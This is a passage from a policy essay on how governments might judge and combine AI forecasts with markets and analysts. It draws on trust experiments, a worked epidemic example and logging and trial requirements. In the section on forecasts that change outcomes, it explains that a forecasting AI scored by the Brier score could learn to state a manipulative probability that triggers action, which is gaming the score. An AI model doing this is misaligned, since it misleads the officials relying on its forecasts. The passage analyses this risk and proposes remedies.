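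Advice to American intelligence agencies treats forecasting as a supplement to existing methods. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends combining it with techniques such as scenario planning and red-team analysis, in which analysts argue an opponent's side. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) proposes that agencies first agree on shared standards for data on geopolitical events, then develop a set of models to assist analysts.

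No public health agency or central bank seems to have published a scored record of the language-model forecasts it uses. Central banks have particular reason for caution because ChatGPT's live forecasts of US inflation were poor in the *ChatMacro* study.

### Trust after one success or one error

Without a published score, officials have to form their own impression of an AI, and one memorable result can easily change it too much. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a paper on forensic science, describes an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues on what psychologists call algorithm aversion. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, and those who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even in a task where the humans made nearly twice as much error.

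Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, studied how trust in AI financial advice develops. In their first experiment, 189 people compared human and algorithmic financial advisers and initially favoured the algorithms. In the second, 294 people went through three rounds of advice. A single error lowered trust sharply, accounting for about 14% of the variation in trust between participants. An explanation after the error restored trust, and there was some evidence that trust rose above its original level.

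Both reactions seem too strong for forecasts. An official who started with the Beta(20, 10) prior used earlier should lower the AI's expected hit rate only from 67% to 65% after one miss. A good explanation for the miss shouldn't raise trust much, since a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any miss. The explanation should count only if it identifies a fault that the developer can fix and test on new questions.

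People also differ a great deal in how readily they rely on algorithms. In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, participants chose between investment funds with human and algorithmic managers. Roughly equal numbers leaned toward each, and those who expected more from the algorithms gave less weight to the algorithms' apparent errors. Two officials could therefore see the same failed forecast and disagree about whether to keep using the system.

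The opposite danger is trusting an AI that is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 difficult two-option questions about science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of these with an adviser, usually a language model, and could change their answers. For the first four, the researchers told the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In some experiments, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

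With this feedback, participants followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In a comparison with human advisers, participants followed the language model 83% of the time and the humans 65%.

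An official who asks an AI about wars over the next five years gets no feedback for years and so resembles the second group. The problem is probably smaller for a ministry than in the experiments, because its analysts have more than five minutes and can check the AI's sources. But feedback on a probability is harder to interpret than feedback on a logic puzzle.

People also tend to judge a decision by its outcome. If the ministry buys vaccine whenever the chance of an epidemic is 11.3%, there will be no epidemic 89% of the time, and critics will call those sensible purchases a waste. Tetlock told the Harvard panel that there is "a lot of hindsight bias" in how people explain events. Ministries can make their decisions easier to judge fairly by recording the probability, the costs and the threshold when they decide.

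Even people who favour AI forecasts may reject one they dislike. Alexander admits he set aside the forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a goal his own movement had committed money and effort to. He reasoned that the question was too unusual for the AIs to answer well. That may be true, but anyone who decides this after seeing the answer can dismiss any unwelcome forecast. Officials should decide, before they ask, which kinds of question they will trust an AI to answer.

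### What an agency could require

An agency could require someone to log every forecast when it is made, along with the exact question, the model version and any information the agency gave the AI. RAND's archive shows how the crowd's forecast changed while each question was open, which helps readers see whether it moved early or only once the result was obvious. If analysts adjust the AI's number, the log should include both figures so that readers can tell whether a good record belongs to the AI or to the analysts. Sealing the forecasts would prove that nobody had revised them.

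Each entry also needs a benchmark forecast. If there is no market price, the benchmark can be an analyst's probability, which the analyst should write down before seeing the AI's. Adding a base rate would show whether the analyst or the AI did better than looking up how often such events happen.

Before any forecast reaches a decision-maker, the agency could run a trial in which the forecasts have no influence. This need not be expensive, since a thousand forecasts would cost $8,000 at the $8 that Alexander paid for one. Finding enough independent questions is harder. If an AI's probabilities are exactly right and differ from the benchmark by 0.15 at about even odds, showing that it is better takes about 275 questions. An agency that could find 30 independent questions a month would need about nine months. It could take a step as cheap as extra hospital testing sooner, because that would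 be worthwhile even at a w of 0.06.

Related questions with lower stakes can provide evidence sooner. For the epidemic, the ministry could ask whether a second country will report cases within a month. Suppose the AI and the market agree that this has a 60% chance of happening if an epidemic is coming and a 10% chance if not. Their forecasts for the second country are then

AI: 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.20

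market: 0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.10 = 0.12.

If a second country reports cases, that favours the AI by a factor of 0.20/0.12, or 1.7, and raises w from 0.46 to 0.58. It also raises the AI's probability of an epidemic to 60% and the market's to 20%, so the combined figure rises from 11.3% to 43%. If no second country reports cases, w falls to 0.43 and the combined figure to 5.4%, below the threshold for buying vaccine. One early result can therefore settle the decision, mainly by changing the estimated risk of an epidemic and only partly by changing how far the AI is trusted.

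Easy questions are more useful when they are closely connected with the event that concerns policymakers. Whether a second country reports cases is closely connected with an epidemic, unlike next month's share prices, even if both questions resolve equally quickly. An agency worried about a border war could ask about reservists, embassy closures and border crossings.

Finally, an agency could ask for intervals instead of rankings. The AI ranks first of two on the five-question record, but the 95% interval for its edge of 0.078 runs from about −0.02 to 0.17, so the market may be better. Officials can also use an interval for w. If reasonable officials put w anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, the chance of an epidemic is between 7.2% and 13.6%. They can then agree to expand hospital testing and keep the schools open, and only the vaccine purchase depends on settling their disagreement about the AI.

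### Forecasts that change what happens

A trial without influence also prevents officials' responses to the forecasts from distorting the AI's score. Suppose an AI correctly gives each of 100 outbreaks a 60% chance of becoming an epidemic if nobody acts. The ministry acts on all of them, which lowers the risk to 15%, so about 15 epidemics happen instead of 60. The AI's expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than always answering 0.5, even though its warnings prevented about 45 epidemics.

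The AI can't solve this by allowing for the ministry's response. Suppose the ministry acts whenever the forecast is at least 30%, and acting cuts the risk from 60% to 15%. Then every possible forecast is wrong, because a forecast of 30% or more brings the risk down to 15% and a lower one leaves it at 60%. The AI gets its best expected Brier score, 0.15, by forecasting 30%, just enough to trigger action, even though the risk is then 15%. The Brier score is therefore not a proper scoring rule here, and an AI trained on it could learn to state whatever number makes the outcome easiest to predict.

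The AI could instead give two forecasts, 60% if the ministry does nothing and 15% if it acts. This gives the ministry what it needs to decide, but if it acts, the outcome tests only the 15% forecast, not the 60% forecast that prompted the action. The forecasts unaffected by any action are mostly low ones, and a record of unlikely events that didn't happen is especially weak evidence of the AI's reliability.

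An agency can get better evidence by choosing at random whether to act when a forecast is close to the threshold for acting. Acting and waiting then have about the same expected value, so the agency could draw lots to decide which of several similar districts get extra testing. It could then compare the forecasts of what would happen without action with the outcomes in the districts that weren't chosen. Random choice would be unacceptable when lives clearly depend on acting, but forecasts in those cases aren't close to the threshold.

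A published forecast can also do harm. Scognamillo warns that predictions of unrest, right or wrong, will tempt some regimes to crack down before anything happens, and may draw unwelcome attention to vulnerable people. The International Organisation for Migration published its Somalia forecast with less geographical detail than it had. If a regime arrests protest leaders because of a forecast, the arrests might prevent the unrest or provoke it, and either way the outcome is no longer a fair test of the forecast. Keeping forecasts secret reduces this danger but prevents outsiders from checking them. Sealed forecasts could reduce the danger and still let outsiders check them, if the agency published the codes at once and revealed the probabilities after the danger had passed.

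Forecasters may also have an interest in the outcome. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) observes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and worries about powerful companies controlling the systems that make them. He quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to make them go there. An AI company could build an excellent record without much foresight if its forecasts moved markets or its clients carried out the policies it predicted.

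### Unproven forecasts and unscored judgment

The case for keeping unproven AI forecasts out of public decisions is strongest when those decisions are hard to reverse. Officials may trust an AI too much from the start and get no feedback to correct them. The public can't examine an unpublished record or vote an AI out of office. Kayyem accepts predictive tools "up to the point of decision" but wants meaningful human judgment and responsibility before anyone carries out a consequential decision. A forecast could still influence the person deciding under her condition, so that person would still need to know how reliable it is.

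Defenders of AI forecasts reply that officials already act on human judgment that nobody scores. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls four men making policy overnight in Downing Street. Her main example is a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales that began in 2014. The Ministry of Justice introduced it without a pilot and forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences by each reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the probation contracts early cost another £467 million. Reoffending figures took two years to arrive, so there was no early warning.

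Tetlock's early research supports this reply. Harford recounts that Tetlock collected testable predictions from political and economic experts and found the predictions barely better than chance. Tetlock also told the Harvard panel that prominent experts have little incentive to give numbers, because the best they can do is tie and they lose status if they are wrong.

None of this shows that an AI would have done better. Gilbert chose a failure, just as promoters choose successes, and nobody knows what an AI would have forecast for the probation reform. But her example shows that refusing to use an AI until it has a long record isn't neutral if the alternative has no record either. In the epidemic case, ignoring the AI means setting w to 0, which assumes that the market is certainly the better guide. That assumption is hard to defend even when the market is busy, and harder when the alternative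 is a minister's hunch. But w should also be well below 1. A small w is enough to justify extra testing, while closing schools would require a very large one.

Harford argues that relying on even a perfectly accurate AI would have a drawback, because forecasting is often valuable for making experts and decision-makers think through what could happen. Research by Tetlock and colleagues also found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. An official who reads "20%" from a screen misses that experience, just as a student who has an AI write an essay misses the experience of writing it. If analysts have to work out their own probability before they see the AI's, they still do that thinking, and the agency can also score its own judgment.
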